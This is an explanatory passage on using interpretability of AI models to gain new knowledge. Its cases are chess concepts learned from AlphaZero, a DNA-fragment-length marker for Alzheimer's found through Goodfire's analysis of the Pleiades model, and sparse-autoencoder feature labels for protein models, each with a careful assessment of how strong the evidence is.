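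People had already learned from AlphaZero without looking inside it. Players had picked out patterns by studying its games, and a book, *Game Changer*, analysed some of them in detail. Using the internals has the advantage of grouping positions that AlphaZero represents similarly, even if a person would see no connection between them. It is not yet known whether this teaches people better. To find out, somebody would have to compare positions chosen using the vectors with positions chosen by a good chess coach, or with positions chosen only because two versions of AlphaZero differed on them.

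In the second phase, each player could also learn some plain facts, such as which move is best in a certain position. Those facts came from the program's output, which a player can trust as one trusts an instrument, so learning them did not require looking inside the network.

The improvement on new puzzles is evidence that the players gained a skill, since they had to find moves nobody had shown them, but it is much weaker evidence that they gained a new concept. Schut and colleagues could have tested for a concept by mixing new puzzles and asking the players which ones belonged together, but they only asked them to choose moves. The researchers also could not say exactly what the positions for one concept had in common. They described that concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which could apply to a great deal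 of good chess. They also connected it statistically with familiar concepts, such as controlling space on the board. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, but nobody has yet supplied one for this concept.

The grandmasters' comments fit the idea of a new skill made from old concepts. One called a plan useful but "not natural". Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The grandmasters were surprised that AlphaZero combined these ideas in positions where a human player would not have considered them.

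### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

A new fact about the world is easier to check than a new concept. The best candidate so far for such a fact comes from *Pleiades*, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells that carry chemical marks called methylation, which affect how genes work. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

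In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for the information the classifier relied on. They expected it to be methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease. Using probes, they found that the activations contained information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which of its features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

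Researchers already used the length of DNA fragments to look for cancer, and they knew why certain lengths are common. For example, DNA often breaks into pieces of about 167 base pairs, the length wrapped around one protein spool in a cell's nucleus plus a short linking piece. But according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically studied whether fragment length could reveal Alzheimer's disease.

To test the idea without the large model, the Goodfire researchers built a simple formula from fragment lengths in different parts of the genome. They started with 2,478 possible measurements, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training group, and tried the formula on 25 people from a separate study. Much as Gekhman and colleagues did to score a model's knowledge, they paired each person who had the disease with each person who did not, and calculated the share of pairs in which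 the person with the disease scored higher. On this measure, called AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably identifies the disease better than chance in this group, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much for us to be confident that it does better than methylation. The combined formula performed at chance level on Parkinson's disease data, which is some evidence that it was not just detecting brain illness in general.

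This only partly confirms the idea. The 25 people came from a different study, but the company that proposed the idea also ran the test. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might be related to how the data were collected. For example, if clinics had stored blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently, and this affected how the DNA broke up, a classifier could use fragment length successfully even though the disease had no effect on it. As with the forged music encyclopaedia, looking inside the model would not reveal the problem.

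The analysis therefore gives good evidence that the classifier relies on fragment length, but much weaker evidence that Alzheimer's disease changes the length of DNA fragments in the blood. The second claim is about patients rather than the model, and it needs larger studies by other groups. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. Calling it a finding seems premature, but the company's more modest description, that interpretability helped it choose which hypothesis to test first, fits the evidence well. Researchers could have measured fragment lengths in Alzheimer's patients without studying the model, but its internals gave them a reason to do so.

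### Thousands of labels for proteins

Researchers hope to make many more such discoveries with models of proteins and genomes, whose inputs mean little to a human reader. *PairSAE* (2026) lists several projects that have trained sparse autoencoders on these models. The autoencoders produce so many features that other AI systems usually have to describe them. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features from ESMC, a protein model. GPT-5 labelled all of them, and classed 2,984 as binding sites for other molecules and 1,189 as related to speeding up chemical reactions.

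Such a catalogue could help biologists decide what to look at, but the labels are not discoveries, because GPT-5 sorted the features into 14 categories that biologists already use. If a feature represented something unknown to biology, GPT-5 would probably give it the nearest familiar description, as would an activation oracle that answers in ordinary English.

The descriptions can also be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, warns that a description may sound coherent and still be demonstrably false. A protein is a chain with two distinct ends, and one description linked a feature to a pattern at one end although the feature was also active at the other. The paper proposes deriving a prediction from each description and testing it. This can show that a description fits the feature,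 which is again a fact about the model. If the description also suggests something new about proteins, such as where a certain molecule binds, a biologist still has to test this in the laboratory.
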